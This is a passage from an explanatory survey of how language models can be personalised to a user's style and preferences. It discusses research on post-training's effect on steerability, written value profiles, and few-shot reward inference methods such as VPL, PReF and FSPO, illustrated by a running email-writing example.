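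The last limit is how strongly the model favours its usual way of writing. If chatty writers outnumbered brisk ones by 100,000 to 1 in the example above, six emails without a pleasantry would barely change our prediction, and we would still put the chance of one in the next email at 78%. This matters because the assistants people use have been trained heavily towards one way of answering.

### Released assistants compared with their pretrained versions

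Developers pretrain a language model by training it to continue text from a very large collection. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes RLHF and DPO. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, to find out how post-training affects steerability.

Many of the tasks involve predicting a person's next survey answer or choice between chatbot replies from their earlier ones. Others contain interchangeable texts (such as poems in one format), random draws from a distribution of numbers, or problems that call for reasoning under uncertainty. Each task has an optional description followed by a series of outputs, each preceded by an input where needed, such as the survey question.

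The comparison covered the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model was given the description and the first few examples, and its score depended on the probability it gave to the next true output. To keep the comparison fair, each instruction-tuned version was tested with three prompt formats, and only the best result was kept.

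On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Nearly all the rest showed no significant difference. On free text, it gave the true output a lower probability in 117 of 144 comparisons and a higher one in 2. Instruction tuning did not reduce ordinary capabilities in the same way. On eight standard benchmarks with the same few-shot set-up, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

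Much of the damage from instruction tuning is overconfidence. In the task that predicts one person's answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after instruction tuning. But its average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Across the three model families and the five multiple-choice tasks held back for testing, average accuracy was about 42.6% for the pretrained models and 42.7% for the instruction-tuned ones. So a system that only has to pick the most likely of a few options may lose little from instruction tuning.

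Overconfidence matters more when the model has to write. A draft consists of hundreds of small choices, and if the model puts nearly all its probability on its top phrase each time, little is left for the phrases Ines would use. Even so, the free-text scores measure how probable the person's actual words were, not whether the person would have liked what the model wrote instead.

Instruction tuning did sometimes help with chatbot preferences, the task closest to learning from preference pairs. On one such task it raised Gemma's accuracy from 38.0% to 44.6% but lowered Qwen's from 52.0% to 46.3%. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues point out that predicting which chatbot answer someone prefers is close to what instruction tuning already optimises for.

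### Training a model to use examples

Spectrum Tuning, the remedy that the same researchers propose, is a different kind of post-training. It starts from the pretrained model and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task, and take its description and a set of examples from it.
2. Shuffle the examples.
3. Put the description first, followed by all the examples in one long sequence. One time in five, leave the description out.
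4. Have the model predict the sequence, but compute the loss only on the outputs and on the marker that ends each one. If the description is missing, skip the first output too, since the model has nothing to base it on.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss.

The model goes through the training data only once, because repeated passes tend to make its probabilities less trustworthy. There were 38,800 sequences.

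When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so the best it can do is spread its probability over every output that fits. By the tenth output, it has seen nine examples from the same source, and it lowers its loss by working out what they have in common. Across thousands of people and sources, the only strategy that consistently lowers the loss is to learn from the examples in the prompt. Because the examples are shuffled, the model also learns that their order carries no information.

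On tasks from data sources that were not in the training set, the tuned models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy changed much less, improving in 3 comparisons, worsening in 2 and staying about the same in 10. On free-text tasks, the tuned models did better in 4 comparisons, worse in 1 and tied in 28. The method therefore recovers the pretrained model's steerability and improves its calibration (how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right), but does not make it much better at guessing what a person will say.

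The tuned model has a clearer advantage over instruction-tuned models when a user wants several different drafts. On tasks with many valid answers, the tuned Gemma, given only a description, produced an average of 40.5 distinct valid answers in 100 outputs, compared with 6.2 for the instruction-tuned version. But the tuned models are worse at ordinary assistant work, and they often ignored precise requests such as a limit of five words. An email assistant needs to offer varied drafts and also follow such requests. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model, but they say the two aims may conflict so much that each needs its own model.

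One of their side experiments suggests that a single pass over suitable data can undo most of the harm from instruction tuning. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models cut their average multiple-choice loss on the test tasks from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard version, which starts from pretrained models.

### Testing whether post-training is the cause

Comparing released models can't show which part of post-training is responsible, since developers change many things at once. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran the training themselves. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. In one of them, a traveller can either fix every day of a holiday beforehand or decide along the way, and the answer depends on how a person feels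 about uncertainty.

For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to prefer one end and another copy to prefer the opposite end, and saved versions along the way. They tested each version on questions it had not trained on, including two whole topics, work and family, that they had kept out of training. They took three measurements:

- Default collapse is how far the model's answers concentrate on the trained side when the prompt doesn't mention any perspective.
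- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model gives the matching answer for both sides, when the prompt describes a side and tells it to answer accordingly.
- Recognition is the share on which it can say which answer expresses which side.

The recognition test shows whether steering failed because the model couldn't identify the answer that fits the user's perspective, or because it could identify that answer but didn't give it.

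The results for Llama 3.1, trained by plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers, are the most detailed:

| Share of new questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The last column comes from a follow-up experiment in which Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed models further, using only recognition questions, such as which of two answers puts the group before the individual. The models became steerable again and mostly kept their trained default. A developer could therefore give an assistant a firm default and still let users steer it toward something else.

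Steerability generally fell as training went on. For the same number of steps, it fell further when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini stayed above 80% on steerability and recognition under the strongest penalty but dropped below 25% under the weakest. Plain fine-tuning had similar effects on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, and RLHF had similar effects on Llama.

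Default collapse also occurred in the RLHF experiments when the people supplying preferences disagreed. With the weakest penalty, it reached 93% when a quarter of the reward model's training labels favoured the other side, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%), and 70% when the labels were split 55/45. This is another case of the pooling problem, in which a majority in the data becomes a near-certainty in the model and the minority has trouble getting the model to answer its way even on request.

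It is less clear that the models had lost the ability to tell the two sides apart. A model that guessed at random would pass the recognition test on about 25% of questions, because it has to be right for both sides. The trained Llama passed on 11%, so it seems to pick the trained answer to two-option questions whatever they ask. Before training, Llama followed instructions on more questions than it passed on the recognition test, so recognition as measured here can't be strictly necessary for steering.

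Free-text answers support this more modest reading. Dierking and colleagues removed the two options and had another language model rate the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested side. When the prompt asked Llama for the side that training had opposed, its average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. That is still on the requested side of the midpoint, even though the model almost never chose that side from a list. The free-text result is more relevant to someone who wants a model to write emails.

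Both studies found that post-training can make a model harder to steer from the prompt, and that a modest amount of further training can restore much of the lost steerability. But they tested different kinds of steering. Spectrum Suite mostly gives the model examples, and the model must infer what they have in common, as in Ines's situation. Dierking and colleagues stated the desired perspective outright. That should be easier for a model to follow, so a failure there is more worrying. However, their training was far more one-sided than any developer's, and they say it is not meant to represent deployed models. They also ran each configuration only once.

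The findings come from Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, none of which is a current flagship assistant. Larger models might make better use of examples, or they might have had even more training towards a single style. We can't tell which from either study.

### Replacing the examples with a summary

If a model makes poor use of raw examples, we could have it summarize what they show and put the summary in the prompt instead. The summary is shorter, and it should omit the examples' topics. *MIRROR* (2026) prompts a model to report on a user's tone, terminology, sentence structure and level of detail, and forbids it to quote whole sentences from the user's texts. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) prompts a model to revise an existing summary each time new choices come in. Other systems infer such descriptions from a user's edits.

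Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much information a summary of a person's past ratings keeps. In their system, a language model called the encoder reads some of those ratings and writes a "value profile", a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new question and gives a probability for each possible answer. They train only the decoder, because training both models together might produce profiles that lead to good predictions but mean nothing to a human reader.

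The "demonstrations" in the paper are the person's past ratings, given as answers to multiple-choice questions such as whether a comment is toxic, not texts the person wrote.

To compare profiles with other kinds of information about a person, they adapted a measure of usable information. Let A be what the decoder knows about the person. The first quantity is the lowest average loss that a decoder f can reach with that knowledge:

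H(answer | question, A) = min over f of the average of −log f(answer | question, A)

The usable information in A is the reduction in loss compared with knowing nothing about the person:

I(A) = H(answer | question, nothing) − H(answer | question, A)

In practice, they fine-tuned one decoder with A and another without it, then compared their losses on people neither had seen in training. The share of the examples' information that a profile keeps is I(profile) / I(examples). For example, if the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the person's past ratings and 0.92 with a profile written from them, the ratings lower it by 0.10 and the profile lowers it by 0.08. The profile has therefore kept 80% of the information.

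The study used six datasets and concentrated on the four largest, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. Past ratings were the most informative, and the profiles kept over 70% of their usable information in all four datasets. Demographic details such as age and religion were less informative than the profiles and added little, except on political opinions, where the full set of details, including party and ideology, predicted more than the profiles did. In the moral-judgment data, each "rater" was a named value, right or duty with its own set of judgments, so the evidence about real people comes from the other three datasets.

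The 70% is a share of what could be learned from the past ratings, which may be only a small part of what there is to know about a person. The figure also depends on which model writes the profiles. It was measured with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and profiles from two smaller Gemma models did not significantly help on the toxicity data.

Some of the information the profiles kept was also not specific to one person. When Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues sorted people into two groups, each with one shared profile, the group profiles kept 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on political opinions. With eight groups, the shared profiles did about as well as individual ones. The group profiles kept much less on hate speech and moral judgments. A summary of Ines's emails might likewise capture the type of writer she is but miss the habits that set her apart from others of that type.

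Writing emails is also a different task from predicting ratings. Someone who finds most jokes harmless can say so in a sentence, but Ines's email style may include her rhythm, her sign-offs and how soon she gets to the request, which are easier to show with examples than to describe.

### Rewriting the summary for each task

A summary can also contain too much, because most of what is known about a user has nothing to do with the email she wants now. We saw earlier that Poole and Jahanbakhsh got better results from two relevant values than from a full questionnaire profile. Liu and colleagues' method, AlignXada, applies a similar idea to free-text profiles. It learns written instructions for rewriting general profiles to suit a particular kind of task.

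The system revises a set of written instructions and leaves every model's parameters unchanged. One model, the refiner, follows the current instructions to rewrite the profiles of 20 sample users. A second model uses the rewritten profiles to do the task, and the system scores the results against the users' real responses. A third model reads a report of the scores and typical failures and revises the instructions. After five rounds, the system keeps the version of the instructions that did best on a separate set of users and applies it to new people. Developers can read the instructions because they are ordinary text.

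Liu and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks with three models, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5-mini. Nine tasks were multiple-choice questions about which reply suits the user, in situations such as emails or translation, and four involved product reviews and rankings. The rewritten profiles were less than a quarter as long as the full ones. They gave better results in 33 of the 39 combinations of task and model, and the average gain across all 39 was 3.82 points. Searching the profile for the passages that best matched the request can miss a preference that matters but shares no words with the request. This method lowered results by 3.46 points on average compared with using the whole profile.

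Individual results varied widely around the average. For professional email, the change was +12.5 points with DeepSeek, −1.5 with Qwen and −0.67 with GPT-5-mini. With 120 test questions, the two losses amount to a question or two each, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

Part of the improvement also comes from how the benchmark was built. Liu and colleagues paired users from two datasets and merged their histories, so every profile contained a lot of easily discarded material from a different source. When they kept the datasets separate, Qwen's average gain fell from 2.27 points to 1.30 on one and 1.69 on the other. On the first dataset, its accuracy rose from about 32.5% to 33.8% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%.

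The experiments never give the model the raw examples, so they don't show whether a good summary beats the examples it came from. Using another language model as a judge, Liu and colleagues found that the general profiles contained only 34.0% of the evidence needed to answer the questions. The rewriting step lost much less. When the general profile contained the necessary preference, the rewritten version kept it 83.3% of the time, and the profile supported 97.5% of the claims in the rewritten version. Most of the loss therefore happened when a model first condensed the user's history, before anyone had said what the summary was for.

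### What a summary costs and what it offers

This loss is hard to avoid, because a summary can't contain more about the user than the examples did. A summary can be easier to use, which is why a shorter profile sometimes works better than a longer one. But if the summary leaves out a habit, later steps can't recover it unless the system has kept the examples.

Generic wording is another risk. The sample summaries in *POPI* (2025), which a model wrote after comparing answers a user liked with answers they didn't, include phrases such as "formal and structured language" and "clear explanations". In one summary, the user's preferred answers include those that "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". The user presumably wanted plain language and either didn't mind inaccuracy or didn't notice it. A model asked to summarise Ines's emails might well write "friendly but restrained", which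 is almost exactly what she said when asked directly, and which ruled out very little.

On the other hand, Ines can read a summary and correct it. If the summary says she addresses everyone by first name, she can add that she does this only with people she knows. If she pasted in six emails instead, she would not find out that the model was following this rule until it greeted a new client too casually. To correct it, she would need to find or write an email that shows the difference.

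Her correction will help only if the model responds sensibly to the words of the summary. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues have some evidence that it would. They took pairs of profiles that led the decoder to very different predictions and asked a Gemini model to match the predictions to the profiles. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model did the matching, not a person, and no user edited a profile. The researchers propose letting people revise their profiles, but they also warn that several different sets of values can explain the same ratings, in which case the encoder may simply pick one.

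Ines has only six emails, so she doesn't have to choose between examples and a written note. The prompt can include the emails to show her phrasing, and a short note that she has checked can add what they don't show, such as that many of her suppliers read English as a second language. The choice is harder with two thousand emails, because the system has to leave most of them out, and showing the model only a handful loses information too.

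## How can a model infer a person's reward from a few choices?

With Ines's six emails in its prompt, a model has only her examples and what it already knew about how people write. A company with many users can also use the choices those users have made. Suppose thousands of people have each picked between a few pairs of answers, and the system recorded who made each choice. Ines, a new user, picks between a handful of drafts, and the system has to predict which of two further drafts she would choose. Her six emails can't be used for this because they come without rejected alternatives, so she would have to spend a few minutes choosing between drafts.

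The three reminders to the late supplier show how other people's choices help a system infer one person's preferences. If Ines picks B over A, a system with information about the two groups of staff can also predict that she prefers C to A. Her group is a latent user variable, z, which the system infers from her choices much as it would infer whether a writer is chatty or brisk. With real users, nobody knows how many groups there are, or whether there are any, so the system has to learn the possible values of z from past users.

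### Turning choices into a vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It trains two networks together. The encoder reads a user's choices and returns a probability distribution over z, which is now a list of numbers. The decoder takes z and an answer and returns a reward. Training maximises

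average of log P(choices | z) − KL(distribution of z given the choices, prior)

where the average is over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The first term is higher when z helps to predict what the user chose. The second keeps the distribution close to a prior, usually a bell curve around zero, unless the choices give good reason to move away from it. Without this term, the encoder could give every past user an arbitrary code, and a new user's z could land somewhere that the decoder had never learned to interpret.

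VPL's encoder reads a fixed number of choices. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, extend the idea to any number. They call their reward model NP-BTL, after neural processes (models that learn from many small datasets how to get from a few observations to predictions) and the Bradley-Terry model, which some papers call Bradley-Terry-Luce. It works in three steps:

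1. A network turns each pair, with the chosen answer first, into a list of numbers.
2. The system averages these lists, and a second network turns the average into z.
3. A decoder takes z and a new answer and returns a reward.

The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the rewards of two answers into a probability, as before. Because of the averaging, the order of the choices doesn't matter, and two pairs produce a z of the same length as ten. But averaging also discards the number of choices, so ten identical choices give the same z as one. This version returns a single z rather than a distribution, so it can't directly represent uncertainty about a person.

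To train the model, Kobalczyk and colleagues repeatedly pick one past user and draw two sets from some of that person's choices. The encoder receives the context set, which has up to ten pairs. They compute the loss on a target set of 20 pairs, which includes the context pairs. At least half of the target set is new, so the model can't do well just by memorising the context. Sometimes the context is empty, which trains the model to make a sensible guess when it has no information about a user.

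The paper's simplest experiment replaces answers with numbers between 0 and 1 and has two equally common types of user. For both types, the reward for a number y up to 0.5 is y. Above 0.5, the first type has a reward of 2y and still prefers higher numbers, while the second has a reward of 1 − y and prefers lower ones. The two types disagree on half of all pairs, so a model that can't tell them apart can be right at most 75% of the time.

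| Choices the model has read | Accuracy on new pairs | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The last column shows what a statistician who knew both reward functions would achieve. The simulated users never make mistakes, so one choice between options that the two types rank differently is enough to identify a user's type. Each random pair has a 50% chance of offering such a choice. NP-BTL does learn to infer the type, but it needs more choices than the statistician, even though the type is the only thing it has to infer. It had at most 50 training updates, so longer training might help.

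Kobalczyk and colleagues then used real prompts and answers with two simulated types of user. One type chose the answer the dataset scored as more helpful, and the other chose the one it scored as more honest. They kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed, so a single model trained on both types was right 50% of the time. With ten choices, NP-BTL came close to models trained separately on each type. It also worked with three types, and with users who weighted the qualities in varying proportions. The inferred vectors formed visible clusters by type when plotted, although the training data didn't label the types.

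### Letting the vector change the writer

NP-BTL only scores answers. In a companion method, NP-DPO, z changes the language model itself. Kobalczyk and colleagues write this as

θ′ = θ ⊙ τ

where θ stands for the model's parameters, τ is a list of adjustments that another network computes from the user's choices, and ⊙ stands for applying the adjustments. This looks as if each user gets new parameters, but the implementation is simpler. A language model processes text through a stack of attention blocks, which combine information from different parts of the text. For each block, the extra network computes scales γ and shifts b from z, and the system replaces the block's output o by

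o′ = γ(z) · o + b(z)

If one number in the output is 2, and Ines's choices produce a scale of 1.5 and a shift of 0.5, the next layer receives 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.5. The stored parameters are the same for everyone, and adapting to Ines takes one pass through the encoder.

Training uses the DPO loss on the target pairs, with the adjusted model in place of the ordinary one. Because the language model and the extra network are trained together, the language model learns to use the adjustments. The experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model, and trained with up to six context pairs per user.

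The results resembled those of NP-BTL, but they measured whether the adjusted model's implicit reward ranked existing answers as the user would. A model can rank answers correctly and still write poor ones. Kobalczyk and colleagues call the adjustment mechanism a prototype and say it needs testing on larger models and datasets.

### Fitting weights on learned rewards

Reward factorisation uses a weighted sum of objectives, as methods with fixed objective axes do, but learns the objectives from choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its method PReF. All users share the learned objectives, called base rewards, and each user has their own weights (λ₁, λ₂ and so on), which can be negative, unlike the weights on fixed axes. The experiments used six or eight base rewards.

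To learn the base rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues arrange past choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition then gives each user a short list of weights and each pair a short list of numbers, whose products approximately reproduce the table. A network learns to predict a pair's numbers from the text of the answers, so it can handle answers nobody has judged. Finally, training adjusts the network and the users' weights together to fit the choices. Many combinations of these numbers predict the same choices, so one set can grow while the other shrinks. A penalty on large user weights prevents this.

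This procedure needs different people to judge the same pairs. The PRISM participants each had their own conversations, so they didn't judge the same pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play the participants, using their survey answers, and collected 50 simulated judgments for each pair.

Once the base rewards are fixed, the system only has to learn a few weights for each new user. It finds them by logistic regression, which is standard, fast, and has a single best solution here. Suppose Ines is choosing between two drafts, and let d₁ and d₂ be the first draft's score minus the second's on each of two base rewards. The system predicts that she will pick the first draft with probability σ(λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are her weights and σ is the logistic function.

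Suppose she has answered ten questions. In eight of them, the drafts differed by one unit on the first base reward only, and she picked the higher-scoring draft six times. In the other two, they differed by one unit on the second base reward only, and she picked the higher-scoring draft once. Leaving out the penalty, the best weights reproduce these rates:

- σ(λ₁) = 6/8, so λ₁ = log 3, about 1.10.
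- σ(λ₂) = 1/2, so λ₂ = 0.

The weight of 0 on the second base reward rests on only two answers, so it is weak evidence that the person is indifferent. To measure the uncertainty in each weight, we can add up p(1 − p)d² over the questions about that base reward, where p is the predicted probability of the choice and d is the difference between the two drafts on that base reward. The total is 8 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.5 for the first and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the second. The standard error of each weight is one divided by the square root of its total, which gives 0.82 and 1.41. The second weight is less certain, so the next question should offer two drafts that differ on the second base reward.

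With more base rewards and pairs that differ on several at once, the same calculation uses a matrix:

uncertainty(d) = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = sum of p(1 − p) d dᵀ over past questions, plus a small constant on the diagonal

The system finds the direction in which uncertainty is greatest and generates two answers that differ along it. In the experiments, 15 questions selected by uncertainty did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

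Ten answers still give only rough estimates of the weights. If the system had asked Ines five questions about each base reward, and her underlying rates were the same, the standard errors would be about 1.0 and 0.9, so her weight on the first base reward could easily be close to 0 or close to 2. Some of this error is harmless because the system only has to put drafts in the right order, and many different weights give the same order.

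### What PReF gains from other users

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL on 84 types of simulated user, each defined by two traits, such as a preference for concise and formal answers. With 5, 10 and 20 choices from a new user, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, while VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%. The paper describes these figures as win rates in one place and as a ranking score in another. The two methods did about equally well with five choices, but VPL stopped improving after ten. A reward model trained on one user alone needed more than 500 choices to reach full performance, which shows how much the shared base rewards reduce the number of choices needed from each user.

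The simulated users suited PReF fairly well because a user defined by two traits is already close to a weighted sum. GPT-4 labeled the main learned directions after seeing the answers that scored highest and lowest along each one. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the traits used to generate the data.

PReF also did better than the instructions that PRISM participants had written for their ideal assistant. Answers that followed those instructions beat ordinary answers in 61.9% of comparisons, while PReF's answers did so in 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. A language model judged the answers on the participants' behalf, so this too is evidence about simulated people.

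The test with real people had 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields. For each of 30 prompts, a volunteer chose between two answers. The first 15 choices were used to set the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 were between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a personalised revision of it. Volunteers chose the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent.

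This is encouraging because the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the system made each personalised answer by writing many revisions in different styles and keeping the one that scored best for that volunteer. The study didn't include a revision chosen for somebody else, so we can't tell how much of the 67% came from matching the volunteer and how much came from revising the answer.

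### Training a model to read choices in its prompt

In few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), the language model reads the user's past choices in its prompt, followed by the new request, and writes an answer, without an encoder or a list of weights. Ines could already give any assistant her past choices this way, but *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model on a great many users so that it learns to make good use of such a prompt. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because each user counts as a separate small learning task.

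At each training step, the system draws a user, puts a few of that person's choices in the prompt and holds back another choice between A and B, where the user picked A. It then reduces the loss

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

Here x is the whole prompt, including the user's earlier choices, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in DPO. h measures how far training has moved the model towards A and away from B. This loss, from a DPO variant called IPO, is lowest at a fixed value of h, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so the odds of A over B should grow by a factor of e⁵, about 150.

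The objective averages this loss over users and over different selections of their choices, so the model should answer the same request differently when different choices precede it. But choices carry little information. Singh and colleagues point out that N choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, which is 16 for four choices and 256 for eight.

In one version, the model first writes a description of the user, then answers using both the description and the user's choices. Training rewards descriptions that are closer in meaning to the true one. Ines could read the description, like the summaries in the previous section, but here the model is trained to write descriptions that capture the user.

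### Making the synthetic users worth learning from

No public collection of choices was large enough for this training, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million. The choices covered three tasks: reviewing films and books in a user's style, explaining things to suit a user's level of education, and answering general questions for 1,500 invented people.

The answers have to be diverse. If every pair offers two versions of the same advice, users have nothing to disagree about, and their past choices don't help a model infer what they prefer. Sampling ten answers from a small Llama model at its usual level of randomness gave an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Asking the model for different viewpoints on each question, then having it answer from each one, reduced the similarity to 0.78. For someone who wants to learn to cook,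 one viewpoint might lead to online videos and another to an evening class. Using several models reduced the similarity to 0.71.

The users must also be consistent. An invented person whose description doesn't mention food might prefer a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another, because the model playing her guessed differently each time. Her first choice then can't help predict her second, and the model in training does best by ignoring the choices in the prompt. When a description left a choice undecided, the system picked an answer at random and added a fact to the description that would settle it in future. This lowered the average entropy of a choice, a measure of its unpredictability, from 0.64 (a 66/34 split) to 0.13 (a 97/3 split).

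Users' preferences also need to overlap, because the model can't apply what it learns about one person to another if they have nothing in common. Singh and colleagues measured how often users disagreed, and they regenerated the data when disagreement was too high.

On average, FSPO's answers beat those of the unpersonalised model 87% of the time with synthetic users (and about 70% with real people). The results for general questions show where the gains came from. All the methods started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the win rates are against that model's ordinary answers:

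| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Choices in the prompt, no extra training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| No extra training, but given the true description | 90.9% |

The IPO row presumably refers to ordinary training on everyone's choices together. If so, much of FSPO's advantage over the untrained model doesn't come from personalisation. The synthetic judges score certain kinds of answer higher, and a model can learn to write those answers without knowing who the user is. Reading the user's choices accounts for the improvement from 72.4% to 82.6%, and the written description adds almost 8 more points.

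A language model judged these win rates from the user's description, using the same procedure that had labelled the training choices. If its judgments differ systematically from those of real people, FSPO would learn those differences and score higher for reproducing them.

### Learning where to start

PReF fits a new user's weights to her choices, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. But zero isn't the best guess about someone new, because most people like roughly the same things. Meta reward modelling, from *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns a better starting point.

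The reward is again a weighted sum of learned base rewards, this time only two of them. Every user starts with the same weights, w₀. The system computes how the Bradley-Terry loss on the user's choices would change with the weights, and takes one step, or a few, in the direction that reduces it:

w_user = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on her choices)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose w₀ = (1, 0), and Ines picks a draft that scores one unit lower on the first base reward and one unit higher on the second. The starting weights gave this choice a probability of σ(−1), or 27%. With α = 0.5, one step changes the weights to about (0.63, 0.37), and the same choice would now have a probability of 43%. The system has moved towards her taste without concluding from a single choice that she is the opposite of everyone else.

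Cai and colleagues train for this adaptation on past users. They take the step using a tenth of a user's choices and measure the loss on the rest. They then adjust w₀ and the base rewards to reduce the loss after the step. This produces the starting point from which a small step helps most, which needn't be the best set of weights for the average user.

They also give more weight to users whom the adapted model still predicts badly. Each user's loss is multiplied by σ((loss − τ)/γ), where the threshold τ separates the harder half of users from the easier half and γ controls how sharp the separation is. With γ = 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.3 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.65, and one whose loss is 0.3 below it gets 0.35.

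Unlike most of the evidence so far, the results come from choices by real people. Cai and colleagues used 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half of the users and adapted to the other half from a few choices each, repeating this with 20 random splits. The accuracy figures are for users outside the training half:

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
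|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Meta reward modelling, older text features | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta reward modelling, newer text features | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The Reddit column shows results from training with 100 choices per user. The other methods appear to have used the older features, so in the fairest comparison meta reward modelling beats the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. Two other methods that learn separate weights for each user did worse than the pooled model on PRISM, at 61.4% and 63.1%. Without the rehearsal, meta reward modelling's accuracy on PRISM also fell to 63.1%.

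These gains are tiny compared with those for simulated users. Chen and colleagues also found that personal weights didn't help to rank answers in PRISM. In the simulations, the experimenters keep only pairs of answers on which a user who cares only about honesty disagrees with one who cares only about helpfulness. Real people agree about most answers, and their choices are noisy. PRISM also has only about six conversations per person, half of them set aside for testing. We expect larger gains with more choices per person, and the Reddit data, which have 50 choices for each new user, weakly support this.

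The methods also leave different things behind for Ines to check:

| Method | Learned beforehand | Computed for a new user | What she could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP-BTL (Kobalczyk and colleagues) | An encoder and a decoder | A vector, in one pass | A list of numbers without names |
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Base rewards | Weights that fit her choices | Weights on rewards that a language model can label afterwards |
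| FSPO (Singh and colleagues) | A model that uses choices in its prompt | An answer, after reading her choices | Her choices and, in one version, a description |
| Meta reward modelling (Cai and colleagues) | Base rewards and starting weights | Weights, in one or a few steps | Two weights without names |

### When new users differ from past ones

All four methods learn from past users what people can disagree about, so they work only if new users resemble past ones. In the experiment with numbers, suppose a new user prefers lower numbers over the whole range. Her choices above 0.5 would match the second type's, so the model would predict that she prefers higher numbers below 0.5 and be wrong about every pair there. More choices above 0.5 would only reinforce this mistake. Choices below 0.5 would contradict both types, and the encoder wasn't trained on any user like that.

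A weighted sum of learned rewards is limited in the same way as fixed axes, because it can't express a preference for plain words if none of the base rewards responds to vocabulary. FSPO is less restricted, since a language model might understand such a preference from its general training, but it learns to infer preferences using choices made by invented people.

Evidence on whether these methods work for new people is limited. Cai and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between users in the training half and the others, but both halves came from the same pool, so the result doesn't show whether the methods work for different kinds of people. The difference would also be small if the methods had learned little about anyone.

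Singh and colleagues came closer with the review task by testing "interpolated" users as well as the trained types. Interpolated users seem to combine tastes the model was trained on separately, such as wanting reviews to be both positive and long. With eight choices in the prompt, FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the trained types and 73.6% for the interpolated ones. With the added description, it was 92.3% and 84.6%. The win rate for prompting without extra training fell further, from 69.1% to 59.1%. So the training helped with new combinations of familiar tastes.

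PReF's volunteers were a new population in a stronger sense, because all the past users were simulated. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that some volunteers were nearly indifferent because the base rewards covered only a few attributes and may have missed what those people cared about. If so, this is the failure we should expect, but these volunteers may simply not have had strong preferences.

Meta reward modelling, which gives extra weight to hard users, was right only about 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of users on PRISM. That is worse than guessing, but it could be mostly chance rather than a sign that these users have unusual tastes. If every user had ten test pairs and the model had the same 65% chance of being right on each, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. The extra weight raised the figure for new users by only 0.7 points.

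A direct test would leave one kind of person out of the training data, such as everyone who dislikes greetings, and then measure how well each method adapts to them. None of these experiments does that. A system could also hold back some of Ines's choices and check its predictions against them. But if she has made only ten, holding back five would weaken the adaptation, and five choices are too few to distinguish a method that is right 65% of the time from one that is right 80%.

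## How can a model learn from what a person writes and corrects?

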